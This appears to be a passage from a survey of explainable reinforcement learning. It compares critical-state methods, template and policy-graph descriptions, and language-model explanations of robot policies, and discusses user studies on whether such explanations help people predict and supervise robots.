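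Cheng and colleagues then tested the importance scores. In each recorded game, they found the continuous stretch that contained the most critical steps, lasting between 10% and 40% of the game. They replayed the game up to that point, replaced the policy's actions with random ones throughout the stretch, and let the policy finish. A larger change in reward means the method was better at finding steps that matter. StateMask produced a larger change than three other methods in all the games.

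They also attacked the policies at 10% of time steps, using each method to choose the steps. The table shows how many percentage points the win rate fell in five games. EDGE is an earlier method that fits a statistical model to recorded games, and "state value" ranks states by the total reward the policy is expected to earn from them.

| Game | StateMask | Best minus average | State value | EDGE |
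|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 84.9 | 36.2 | 0.4 | 63.0 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 35.9 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| Connect 4 | 35.4 | 22.6 | 26.3 | 33.3 |
| DouDizhu | 29.9 | 25.2 | 18.6 | 0.3 |
| StarCraft II | 83.0 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 70.0 |

StateMask did best throughout, though its lead over the runner-up in Connect 4 and StarCraft II is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Cheng and colleagues attribute the state-value ranking to Huang's and Amir's papers, but both papers compare actions within a state. Best minus average is therefore the fairer comparison, and it came second in only two of the five games. The fidelity test also favours StateMask, because its mask was trained on the effects of random actions, which the test also measures. The table has no figures for attacks at randomly chosen steps, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from choosing the right moments.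 In StarCraft II, the policy lost at least 70 points under every method, so the choice of moments may not have mattered much.

*RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) simplified the training by having the mask maximise the masked policy's reward plus a small bonus for each randomised step. The paper reports similar fidelity with much faster training. This method assumes that random actions are never better on average than the policy's own, which may be false for exactly the states a supervisor needs to see. If the arm always pushes parts into the full chute, a random action would do better, so the new mask would randomise that step and mark it as unimportant. The original mask would tend not to randomise it, since doing so would move the reward away from the original policy's. *StateMask* had already tried maximising the masked reward, without the bonus, and found lower fidelity for policies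 that were not well trained.

*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) looks for critical states in recordings of episodes, without access to the policy. It trains a network to predict the return from a recording and then masks parts of the recording to find the states on which the prediction depends. But a state can help predict the return even if a different action there would not have changed it. For example, a part lying on the floor is a good predictor of failure, when it is already too late for the arm to act.

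To test SCRIM, Ciftci and colleagues let the adversary disturb the policy only at steps where the score was high, then, for comparison, at the same share of steps chosen at random, with 100 runs per condition. They also repeated the first test with an adversary and critic from halfway through training. The table shows the fall in success rate in percentage points.

| Task | Share of steps disturbed | High-scoring steps | Random steps | High-scoring steps, half-trained networks |
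|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 5% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Turning a faucet | 5% | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| Inserting a peg | 30% | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Hammering a nail | 10% | 20 | 1 | 23 |

Disturbing high-scoring steps did at least twice as much damage in every task. With 100 runs, a gap of 7 points in one task could be chance, but the hammer result is clear and the difference is in the same direction in all four tasks. Random noise of the same size at the high-scoring steps barely reduced success. A high score therefore indicates that the robot is vulnerable to a particular small error at that step, though ordinary motor jitter may do no harm.

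The half-trained networks did no better than random selection in three of the four tasks, so how far a critical state can be trusted depends on how well the network that scored it was trained. A clip of the arm reaching for a part would not show that the critic's training had stopped too early. If the factory has a simulator, an engineer can check for this before anyone shows the clips to the co-worker, by disturbing the arm at the selected steps and at random ones and comparing the results.

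## How can a policy be described in template sentences?

A template sentence states what the parts lifted by the inspection arm have in common. After watching ten clips of the arm in critical states, the co-worker would still have to work this out herself. The sentence is always readable because people wrote the phrases for its communicable predicates in advance, but it may describe the arm's behavior incorrectly.

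### From a question to an answer

Hayes and Shah first build a model of the controller's behaviour. According to *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), operators mark the program variables and functions they consider important, and the system learns the model from demonstrations. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) treats this as an early example of a policy graph, in which each node stands for all the states with the same answers to the predicates. The program estimates probabilities by counting how often the robot takes each action at a node and which node follows. If the log has 50 moments at one node and the arm lifted the part in 45 of them, the estimated probability of lifting is 0.9.

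To answer "When do you inspect a part?", the program then goes through four steps:

1. It matches the question to the template "When do you…?" and identifies the action.
2. It searches the model for the states in which the robot takes that action.
3. It looks for a short logical formula over the predicates that is true in those states and false in the others.
4. It replaces each predicate in the formula with its phrase and completes a sentence such as "I inspect a part when the part is within reach."

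The system also answers two other kinds of question, mainly by changing the second step. "Why didn't you inspect the part?" is about a particular occasion, so the system compares the state at that moment with states in which the robot does inspect, and describes the difference. For "What will you do when the feed is off?", it finds the states in which the feed is off and looks up the actions the robot takes there.

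When something goes wrong, the most useful question is probably why the robot didn't take a particular action. Suppose a cracked part passes the arm, the co-worker asks why, and the answer is that the camera does not see a part. She can see the part herself, so she knows to have someone check the camera or the detector. Hayes and Shah present this kind of fault diagnosis by non-experts as one purpose of their system.

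### Delivery, pole balancing and part inspection

Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on three controllers. One learned a delivery task by tabular reinforcement learning, which stores a value for each state-action pair in a table. Another used deep reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. The third inspected parts using hand-written conditional logic.

The inspection task is the closest to the co-worker's situation, but it provides the least evidence about learned policies because there was no network to explain. However, anyone can check the generated sentence against the conditions in the code. In the other two tasks, the policy was learned, and nobody had written down a correct answer for comparison.

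Pole balancing shows that the approach works with a neural network, though on simple input. The usual version of the task describes the state with four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. A predicate such as "the pole is leaning to the right" is true when one of these numbers is above zero, so it needs no separate detector.

Hayes and Shah compared the generated descriptions with ones from experts. Agreement with an expert is good evidence that a sentence is sensible and readable, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the policy, since experts may describe how the task should be done. For example, an expert and a program whose predicates cover only the pole might both produce the sentence "the cart moves right when the pole falls to the right." If the network also responded to the end of the track, both descriptions would omit that.

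### Finding the shortest formula

The third step is a standard problem in electronic circuit design, where engineers want the smallest formula that gives the right output for every input. Hayes and Shah use the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. It lists the combinations of predicate values for which the formula must be true and merges any two that differ in a single predicate, dropping that predicate. When no more can be merged, it picks the smallest set of resulting terms that covers the whole list.

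Take three predicates for part inspection: the feed is on, the camera sees a part, and the part is within reach. They have eight possible combinations. Suppose the log contains five of them, and the arm inspects in just one.

| Feed on | Camera sees a part | Part within reach | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Arm inspects |
| Either | Either | No | Arm does not inspect (four combinations) |
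| No | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| No | No | Yes | Nothing |

If the program counts the unseen combinations as cases where the arm does not inspect, it has nothing to merge, so the sentence must include all three predicates: "I inspect a part when the feed is on, the camera sees a part and the part is within reach."

Circuit designers often let a formula be true or false for unseen inputs, whichever makes it shorter. That works for a circuit whose inputs can never take those values. In this example, it lets the program merge the first row with the third, which removes the feed from the formula. Merging the last two rows does the same, and combining the two results removes the camera. The sentence becomes "I inspect a part when the part is within reach."

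Both sentences fit the log, but they differ on all three unseen combinations. One of these is a stopped feed with a part in front of the arm, which is what the co-worker would face while clearing a jam. The short sentence implies that the arm will move in this case, and the long one that it won't. The log supports neither. Having more conditions doesn't make the long sentence more cautious, because if the co-worker relied on it, she might put her hand next to an arm that nobody has observed with the feed off.

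The obvious remedy is to put the policy in the missing situations and record what it does. In this example that takes three tests, preferably in a simulator. If the tests aren't possible, the program could at least list the combinations it has no data for, so that the co-worker doesn't mistake the minimiser's choice for something the arm has done.

### Overstatement and understatement

Descriptions rarely fit even the observed states perfectly. The robot may act differently in two states where every predicate has the same value, and no formula over those predicates can distinguish them. Engineers may also prefer a short sentence with some errors to an exact one that is too long to remember.

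A sentence overstates when its condition holds but the robot does not take the action, and understates when the robot takes the action without the condition holding. Suppose the arm inspects in 60 of 200 logged states, the sentence's condition holds in 50, and both are true in 45. The sentence then overstates in 5 states and understates in 15.

| | Arm inspects | Arm does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
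| Condition holds | 45 | 5 |
| Condition does not hold | 15 | 135 |

The arm does not inspect in 140 of the 200 states, and the sentence wrongly implies that it does in 5 of them, so the overstatement rate is 5/140, or 3.6%. The arm inspects in the other 60 states, and the sentence misses 15 of them, so the understatement rate is 15/60, or 25%. Overall, the sentence is right in 180 states, or 90%. This figure is misleading because the arm usually doesn't inspect. Even "I never inspect", which misses every inspection, would be right in 70% of the states.

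Adding a clause can reduce one error while increasing the other. Suppose "or the part is longer than 20 cm" makes the sentence cover 15 more states, and the arm inspects in 12 of them. Understatement falls to 3/60, or 5%, and overstatement rises to 8/140, or 5.7%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the co-worker uses the sentence. If she reaches over the belt whenever it implies that the arm will stay still, understatement could injure her. If she stops checking parts that it implies the arm will inspect, overstatement lets faulty parts through.

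These rates count each state once, but the arm may spend most of its time in a few states. If the 15 missed states are common ones, far more than 25% of the inspections the co-worker sees will be unexplained. It would be better to report the rates per time step as well, and to calculate them on runs that the program didn't use to write the sentence.

Feng, Ghasemi and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples for Robotic Planning Explained in Structured Language*, show how aiming for brevity can encourage overstatement. They start with a safety requirement that a robot's plan can violate and a model of the plan, which contains the possible states, the actions available in each and the probabilities of what follows. Their method produces sentences of the form "The robot (action) when (condition)", which together describe one way the violation can happen. An optimiser chooses the actions, states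 and sentences together to minimise the number of sentences.

In a small example, a warehouse robot must have at most a 0.3 probability of entering an area reserved for people. A violation involves six cells of the warehouse map, and describing each separately takes six sentences. The robot moves south in all three of the cells that lie north of the pick-up area, so the optimiser replaces three sentences with "The robot moves south when north of pick-up area", reducing the total to four.

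Feng and colleagues warn that the robot might not move south from every position north of the pick-up area. The optimiser requires a sentence for every state in the violation, so the explanation cannot understate the behaviour there, but it does not penalise a sentence whose condition also holds where the robot does something else. They call an explanation "sound" if each sentence matches the behaviour in at least one state of the violation, a much weaker requirement than the word may suggest to a supervisor.

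On larger maps, with 100 to 2,500 states, the program needed three sentences each time, although the violations involved between 9 and 99 states. It took at most about 32 seconds, while an earlier method that minimises the number of states exceeded the one-hour limit on the three largest maps. The larger maps kept the same layout of charging station, pick-up area and human zone, which makes the constant number of sentences less surprising. But the result shows that the length of a description can depend on how varied the behaviour is rather than on the number of states.

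### Predicates that people have to choose

A template sentence can mention only what someone has written a predicate for. If the arm responds to the shadows of long parts but the engineers wrote a predicate only for length, the sentence will be about length. Its overstatement and understatement rates may still both be close to zero, because they measure how well the sentence matches behaviour on the log, not whether it names what the arm responds to.

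Adding more predicates helps with this but causes other problems. Twenty predicates have 1,048,576 combinations, so a log of 10,000 time steps covers less than 1% of them. The sentence therefore depends largely on how the program treats combinations that are not in the log. If the program can count each one either way, it may pick up a coincidence in the log, such as a warning lamp that happened to be on whenever the arm lifted a part. If they all count as "does not inspect", the sentence may turn into a long list of the situations in the log.

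The computation also grows with the number of predicates. A term in the formula can include each predicate, include its opposite or leave it out, so twenty predicates allow 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible terms. Faster approximate methods exist, but they may return a longer formula than necessary. In practice, the engineers have to select a few predicates for each kind of question, which requires them to guess beforehand what the policy depends on.

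The description also depends on the recorded behaviour being current. If the supplier retrains the arm overnight, yesterday's log may support a sentence that is no longer true. Topin and Veloso therefore check every recorded step against the current policy and discard those where it would now choose a different action. This can leave gaps where the policy has changed, and the engineers then need new runs to fill them.

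### Grouping states by value

A sentence such as "I lift the part when it is within reach" describes only one decision. Topin and Veloso designed abstract policy graphs to describe sequences of decisions. The nodes are groups of states that the policy treats alike, and the links give the probability of moving from one group to another. A supervisor can follow the links to predict what the robot will do several steps ahead, or look for loops in which it might get stuck.

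Their program needs a deterministic policy, recorded transitions and an estimate of the value *V* of each state, which is the total reward to expect from there. It first groups the recorded states by the policy's action. It then splits the groups according to yes-or-no features, always choosing the feature with the greatest importance. For a feature *f* within a group, this is the size of

*I* = (*q*₀ − *q*₁)√(*p*₀*p*₁)

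where *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the average values of the states without and with the feature, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the shares of such states. The splitting stops when no importance exceeds a threshold. Every group then has a description in terms of the features that the program used to create it, such as "item 2 is present and item 3 is present", and a program can put this into words.

The square root makes rare conditions less important. Suppose that among the states where the arm lifts a part, a full scrap chute lowers the value by 4. If the chute is full half of the time, the importance is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If it is full 1% of the time, the importance is only about 0.4. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in their experiments, the program would split the group in the first case but not in the second. The graph would then merge the full chute with ordinary operation, even though a supervisor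 needs to know about rare situations that lower the value this much.

They tested the method on an artificial manufacturing problem, in which a policy makes an item out of other items that it may have to make first. With 15 items, there are 32,768 states. The program classified features as important or unimportant to how the policy treats a state. It classified over 93% of features correctly when given 10% of the states that could occur before the goal, and 98.7% when given 80% of them. The graph predicted later actions correctly every time when the outcomes of actions were certain, but with random outcomes its accuracy declined steadily for actions further ahead.

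The graphs also stayed small as the problems grew from 32 states to more than a billion, with the number of groups growing more slowly than the number of items. But the experiments used exact values from a planning algorithm and features that were already yes-or-no. A robot's learned value estimates would be less accurate, and someone would have to extract the features from its camera images. Topin and Veloso had begun a user study but did not report results.

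Saulières describes a later method, CAPS (2022), which builds a graph of abstract states, writes a sentence for each, and highlights the most important ones using Huang and colleagues' approach to critical states. This seems sensible, because a supervisor may not have time to read a sentence about every state. But the selection has the same limitation as Huang and colleagues' approach, since a policy's probabilities identify critical states only under certain kinds of training.

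### Letting a program find the conditions

A program can also learn the conditions from the policy, so engineers don't have to write predicates. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe methods that use decision trees to divide the states by the action the policy takes. They point out that the resulting conditions may need explaining too. For instance, a tree could produce the predicates "sugar high" and "sugar low" using a threshold that means nothing to the user.

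Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, take this approach further for policies that output continuous movements. Their program runs the policy, groups the states it visits into clusters, adds small random changes to the cluster centres, and queries the policy for its action in each altered state. This gives the program the policy's actions in many situations that the recorded runs did not contain. The altered states stay close to the visited ones because covering the whole state space at random becomes impractical when the state has many dimensions.

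The program then divides the states with a tree in which each test uses a weighted sum of measurements, and fits a linear formula for the action in each region. It merges neighbouring regions when one formula is accurate enough for both, and shortens the conditions with the Quine–McCluskey method. For example, if one region requires conditions A and B, and a region merged with it requires A and not B, the merged region requires only A. The tree assigns every possible state to a region, so this method has no unseen combinations to fill in, and any extrapolation to unfamiliar states happens earlier, when the program fits the tree.

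In a task where a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, two rules did as well as the original network. One sets the acceleration to 0.8*x* + 0.4, where *x* is the car's position, and the other uses both position and speed. An engineer can check these rules by hand, but they would be of little use to the co-worker, especially because the conditions for choosing between them are also weighted sums.

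Across nine simulated control tasks, the rules generally achieved as much reward as the best competing readable models while being smaller. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also found that matching the policy's individual actions more closely did not always improve performance, because small errors can build up and lead the system into different states. Similarly, a description in sentences may have low error on separate logged states but still be a poor guide to how a whole task will unfold.

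The rules are readable, though not written in everyday language, and they also helped to find weaknesses in the policy. The researchers mirrored a rule, for example from left to right, and made the policy follow it in the mirrored situation. If this raised the reward, the original policy had been handling one side worse than the other. In a simulated swimming task, the best of these changes improved the reward by 4.2%.

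Six language models scored the readability of ORCAID's rules on 15 questions and mostly scored them higher than decision trees and other rules. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left a survey of people for future work. The scores may reflect qualities such as brevity, but they don't show whether a person can predict the robot's behavior from the rules. The rules are also only a readable copy of the policy, with the limits that all such copies have.

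### Answers about goals

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues criticise models like Hayes and Shah's because their answers cover only immediate results, and propose adding goals to a policy graph. The user suggests what the agent may be trying to achieve, such as delivering soup in a cooking game, and the program calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour points towards that goal at each moment. The program can then answer questions about what the agent is about to achieve, how it will do so, and why it took a particular action.

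These answers are closer to the explanations people usually give each other. The method needs only observations of states and actions, so it also works for a robot whose supplier reveals nothing about the network or the reward. But the user supplies the goals as well as the predicates, and a high number shows only that the robot's behaviour tends to lead to a goal. An arm that lifts every dark part would score well on "find cracked parts" in a factory where most dark parts are cracked. A setting balances the reliability of an explanation against how much of the behaviour it covers, so a user who wants a goal for every action has to accept weaker evidence for some of them.

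### Correcting a policy with a rule

If the co-worker learns from a sentence that the arm does something wrong, they will want to change that behavior. Brawer, Ghose and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays*, let people do this without retraining the network. The user gives a command in a fixed form, and a program translates it into an if-then rule. The program applies this rule on top of the learned policy, changing the probabilities of the actions while the robot is running.

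A rule can lower or raise an action's probability, or transfer it to another action. Suppose the arm's policy gives lifting a probability of 0.7, waiting 0.2 and pushing the part into the scrap chute 0.1. The co-worker orders the arm not to push when the chute is full. If the rule removes pushing and rescales the rest, lifting rises to 0.78 and waiting to 0.22. If she asks it to wait instead of pushing, waiting rises to 0.3 and lifting stays at 0.7.

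The same rule then also describes what the robot now does, and it is more likely to be accurate than a sentence fitted to a log, because it helps choose the action. This applies only to the behaviour that the rule controls. The network still determines everything else, and the co-worker knows no more about that than before. The rule also depends on its predicates. If the detector reports that a full chute is empty, the rule will not apply and the arm may push the part anyway.

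Brawer and colleagues tried the method on cooking tasks, in simulation and on a physical robot that helped a person prepare breakfast. They describe these tasks as a proof of concept. The robot located the ingredients by their colour, which is much easier than recognising a crack in a part. Commands had to follow templates, so a user could correct only what somebody had provided words for.

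## What changes when a language model writes the explanation?

A language model, a network trained to continue text, can answer questions that nobody wrote a template for, and its answers sound more natural. But it may name a cause only because that cause is likely, whereas a template program checks its predicates against the log. How much the co-worker can learn about the arm from the model's answer depends mainly on the information the model is given.

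### Reasons a person might give

An early system of this kind explained moves in Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to get past cars and across floating logs. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, collecting 225 pairs of actions and spoken reasons. They used these pairs to build a grammar that produces similar sentences for any situation in the game, then trained a translation network on the grammar's output. The network receives the state before a move, the move and the state afterwards, and returns a sentence.

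The network's sentence is presented as a rationalisation, meaning the explanation a person would probably give if they had been in control, and it need not reflect how the agent really decides. On three maps, the sentence matched the grammar's rule for the situation in 69% to 80% of test cases, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. This accuracy measures how well the sentence fits the situation, not how well it describes the policy. Two policies that make the same move for different reasons will get the same sentence, and that sentence may draw on the state after the move, which neither policy had seen when it chose.

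Fifty-three participants, who watched three robots behave identically, still ranked the one that gave rationalisations above one that announced its moves and one that displayed numbers. One participant said that the explanations made it possible to get into the robot's mind, although the network that wrote them had no access to the robot's decision-making. Milani and colleagues' warning about convincing but ungrounded explanations applies here. Ehsan and colleagues value rationalisations for being quick and easy to understand, and suggest adding other methods when accuracy matters.

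### Explaining a log of what the robot did

Language models can now produce rationalisations without a collection of human commentary. An engineer can paste in a log of the arm's states and actions and ask what happened. *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could understand an agent from such a log. According to the summary by Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025), the models struggled to reconstruct the agent's intentions or policy.

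Newer models write better explanations, but may partly rely on what they remember about the task. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues (2026) collected 91 failures from two simple simulations, crossing a frozen lake and landing a spacecraft. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explained each failure. For the spacecraft, they were given the last 50 steps of the flight. The researchers then removed the simulation's well-known name, "Lunar Lander", reversed the state representation in the prompt, and asked about the same flights again.

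The explanations from GPT-5 and Llama became less correct, while their scores for helpfulness and the other criteria stayed level or rose. DeepSeek-R1's explanations became more correct. This fits the idea that GPT-5 and Llama had been relying on what they learned about Lunar Lander in training, though the reversed numbers may also have been harder to interpret. The differences were modest, and GPT-5 scored all the answers, including its own. The disguised version is still closer to the co-worker's situation, since no model has been trained on thousands of pages about her factory's arm.

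Even a correct answer in this test only describes the crash. "The craft was tilted and spinning too fast" may be true of the flight, but it doesn't explain what made the policy fire the main engine.

Language models can also summarise many runs at once. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes a system that turns recorded runs into text, summarises them in stages and merges several candidate summaries into one. Users strongly preferred its summaries to selected clips, and the summaries closely matched expert analyses. Merging removes errors that occur in only some of the candidates, but not an assumption that the model makes every time.

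### An agent that explores before it rescues

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found such an assumption in GPT-4, a model from 2023. In their simulated search-and-rescue task, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. A "Rescue" agent deals with rubble and victims as it finds them, and a "Search" agent explores all the rooms first. The agents followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the right explanation.

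Their method trains a decision tree to copy the agent, finds the branch the tree follows in the current state, and gives GPT-4 the tests along that branch as text. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations in two other conditions, one with recorded states and actions and one with no representation of the agent's behaviour. The table covers ambiguous moments, when both kinds of agent would take the same action now but different ones next. An expert checked 20 explanations for each condition, and GPT-4 then predicted the next action from its own explanation.

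| What GPT-4 received | Strategy correct, Rescue agent | Strategy correct, Search agent | Next action correct, Rescue agent | Next action correct, Search agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of the decision tree | 90% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% | 80% | 5% |
| No representation of behaviour | 70% | 0% | 80% | 30% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 treated the Search agent as a rescuer every time. It invented a cause that fit the task description, and the explanation then led to the wrong next action. It also identified the Rescue agent's strategy 70% of the time without any representation of its behaviour, because that agent acted as expected. An explainer tested only on a well-behaved inspection arm could pass for the same reason, then fail when the arm does something strange, which is when the co-worker most needs an explanation.

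Even with the branch, only 35% of the explanations for the same ambiguous moments correctly named the Search agent's particular goal. The branch also comes from a copy of the policy. The tree needs structured inputs such as positions, so it can't work directly from the arm's camera images.

### Turning attributions into sentences

Belouadah and colleagues gave language models the output of integrated gradients, a method that assigns each measurement a share of the policy's decision. The prompt also contained the state, the action, a description of how each engine affects the spacecraft, and a list of common mistakes to avoid. Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness, based on whether it was correct about the physics and connected the action to the agent's goal. A separate fidelity score measured whether the explanation mentioned the measurements with the largest shares. The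 table shows average soundness for Lunar Lander over 15 states and three runs.

| Model | Single answer | After repeated critique and revision | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Among the large general-purpose models, 27% to 42% of single answers were unsound or unfaithful, and the smaller Llama models did worse. A typical error is to claim that an engine corrects a tilt when it actually makes the tilt worse. The score does not separate wrong causes from wrong numbers. The two models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, made almost no errors, so newer models will probably make few on tasks this simple.

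A perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful to the policy. High fidelity means only that the text repeats the attributions accurately, so if integrated gradients misses an input, the text will omit it too. More seriously, an explanation that the agent "pushes left to move away from the pad" gets zero for soundness because it contradicts the goal of landing there. But a policy can make mistakes, so that explanation may be true. The prompt also instructs the language model to explain how the action helps the craft land safely. If an engineer used a similar prompt for an arm that pushes parts into a full chute, the model would have to make up a benefit.

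Scoring by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also had three language models score the explanations and vote. The vote matched the experts' soundness score for 76.3% of 198 explanations, hardly better than the 74.7% match from giving every explanation the top score. The models identified 66% of the unsound explanations but only 1 of the 12 partly sound ones. They often missed flaws because fluent text with a few correct statements hid what was vague or missing. When the researchers added explanations with deliberate errors, the models identified 76 of 95 unsound ones. Scores from a single model, such as those Suntharamoorthy and colleagues obtained from GPT-5, therefore need some caution, although one of the researchers reviewed all of those by hand and found them mostly reliable.

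### One question through TalkToAgent

A language model can also work with tools that query the policy and run it again. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, built such a system around GPT-4.1 and a learned policy that controls two pumps to keep the water in connected tanks at target levels. Suppose a user asks what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the policy from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds. Each pump would run at 8 volts when the error in one tank's level is negative, and at 1 volt otherwise. The system answers in five steps, with a separate language-model agent for each writing or checking role:

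1. The coordinator selects the tool for comparing policies and passes on the times and the rule.
2. The coder writes a program for the on-off controller.
3. A simulator runs this controller for the requested period, then returns control to the learned policy.
4. The evaluator checks whether the run did what the user asked. If it didn't, or if the program crashed, a debugger advises the coder, who tries again.
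5. The explainer receives the plots for both controllers and writes the answer.

In this case the answer was that one tank dropped sharply below its target, the other overshot, and the reward was lower than under the learned policy. The user can check all of this against the plots. The answer also gave the aggressive switching between 1 and 8 volts as the cause. The user can't confirm that from the plots, because the two controllers differ in more than how abruptly they switch. A further run with a smoother controller could test the claim.

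The wording can also leave out what the user wanted to know. Another question was whether the opposite control would stop one tank's level from first moving the wrong way. Kim and colleagues write that in the simulation it immediately relieved the problem in that tank but worsened it in the other. The full answer they print omits this benefit, and its conclusion is that both immediate and long-term control got worse.

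GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5% of 90 sample questions when its prompt included examples, and the weakest model tested scored 85.0% without them. The debugger greatly reduced failures to produce a working controller. But Kim and colleagues judged the final explanations only qualitatively, so there is no error rate for the sentences that users read. The tools can also be wrong. When the researchers corrected an error in their attribution code, the results changed slightly. For the inspection arm, the system would also need a simulator that produces realistic camera images.

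### Tracing a sentence back to a computation

| Who writes the explanation | Which questions it covers | What a statement can be traced to |
|---|---|---|
| Template program | Those with a template and suitable predicates | Counts over logged states |
| Language model with a log | Almost any | Events in the log, but no computation that supports the stated cause |
| Language model with attributions or a tree branch | Mostly why the policy took one action | The other method's output, where the text repeats it |
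| Language model with tools | Those that a tool can answer | A query or a run, except for the model's interpretation |

Template sentences are the easiest explanations to trace to their source but the least pleasant to read. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 29 participants clearly preferred GPT-4's description of a decision tree branch to a template version of the same branch. GPT-4 had made the text more natural by adding an inference about the agent's goal that isn't in the tree.

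Readers can't be relied on to notice when such additions are false. Participants' odds of marking an explanation as faulty were 1.6 times as high when it contained invented information, but the standard error implies a range from about 0.3 to 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect inventions. The estimate is too imprecise to prove that, but it doesn't show that people can detect them either.

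Keeping the computation next to the sentence, as *TalkToAgent* does with its plots, is safer. A program could also compare every number in the text with the tool's output and mark claims that no output supports. This would catch wrong numbers but not unsupported claims about causes.

Checking the causes given in an explanation requires a different test, such as predicting the policy's actions from the explanation alone. The prediction should be about a new situation, because an explanation like "I lifted the part because it was cracked" already states the current action. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a suitable design for language models that explain themselves. Participants guess the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. The instructions stress that they should guess what the model will answer,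 even if they think that answer is wrong.

The comparison without an explanation is essential, as the 80% accuracy for the Rescue agent in the table shows. A correct explanation can also score low. When the Rescue agent was about to complete a goal, all the tree-based explanations were correct, but they led to the right next action only 40% of the time because they covered only the goal that was about to end.

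An engineer can also change "lifted the part" to "let the part pass" in the log and ask for an explanation again. If the language model justifies both actions in the same state with equal confidence, its reasons are not evidence about the policy.

### Reasoning text that comes before the action

Robot models such as RT-H and π0.5 generate short descriptions before they move. The network can use these descriptions when it computes the action, whereas an explanation written after the action cannot have affected it.

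Engineers can test directly whether the text affects the action. They could replace "the part is cracked" with "the part is sound", leave the image unchanged, and see whether the arm still lifts the part. If it does, the text didn't decide that action and may be a rationalisation, even though the model wrote it before the arm moved. This could happen if the training examples pair recorded movements with reasons that someone added later, since the network can learn to produce both from the image without connecting them. If the edit changes the action, the text does affect it, but may still leave out other things the action depends on.

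Admoni proposes another check for language models that produce both a decision and an explanation, which is to compare the parts of the input that influenced each. In her benchmark, how closely these matched had little relation to the model's accuracy on its task. If the same holds for robots, a robot model's high success rate is no reason to believe the explanations it writes before acting.

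## Do these explanations help people predict and supervise a robot?

Some of them do, but it depends on what researchers measure. They may measure whether, after seeing an explanation, the co-worker says she trusts the arm more, picks the better of two arms, predicts what the arm will do next, works out what it is trying to achieve, or stops it at the right moment. She could do well at one of these and badly at another, for example by recognising that a new arm is better than the old one without knowing when to stop it. Many methods have never been tested with people. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

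### Wrong actions and missing states in Pong

Huang and colleagues ran two experiments on whether critical states help people decide when to trust a policy. In the first, 72 online participants learned about a policy for Pong. Five groups each saw a different set of critical states, and a sixth read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. The researchers built the sets by hand so that each contained at most one error. One set was correct, one showed a wrong action, one left out an important state, and two included a state that wasn't critical, with the error milder in one than in the other.

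Participants then rated how much they trusted the policy, whether they would use it and whether it needed their help. They also said whether they would take control in each of six game positions.

People who had seen a wrong action gave significantly worse ratings on all three questions than people who had seen the correct set (*p* < 0.0001). Missing or spurious critical states had no significant effect on the ratings, and only a weak effect on takeovers (*p* = 0.11). This is a problem for the idea that a passenger can learn from what is missing from a car's critical states. To do so, she has to think of the missing situation herself and then conclude that the policy may handle it badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because Pong is so simple. With about 12 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

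The test included two critical positions. Almost half of the participants who saw a correct set still chose to take over in such a position, even though the set had shown the policy acting properly in similar ones.

### Fewer takeovers from both driving policies

In the second experiment, sixty participants judged the two motorway-driving policies, using critical states taken from the trained policies. The worse policy crashed only slightly more often than the better one (about once every 640 time steps, compared with once every 700), but it failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. One group saw ten critical states of each policy, another saw a one-minute recording of each, and the third saw each policy in randomly chosen states.

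Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in each of nine traffic scenes, but they never had to take over a moving car. The group that had seen critical states was significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (*p* = 0.001), while neither comparison group made this distinction. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly. People may find it easier to judge a particular scene than to rate their trust in a policy with one number.

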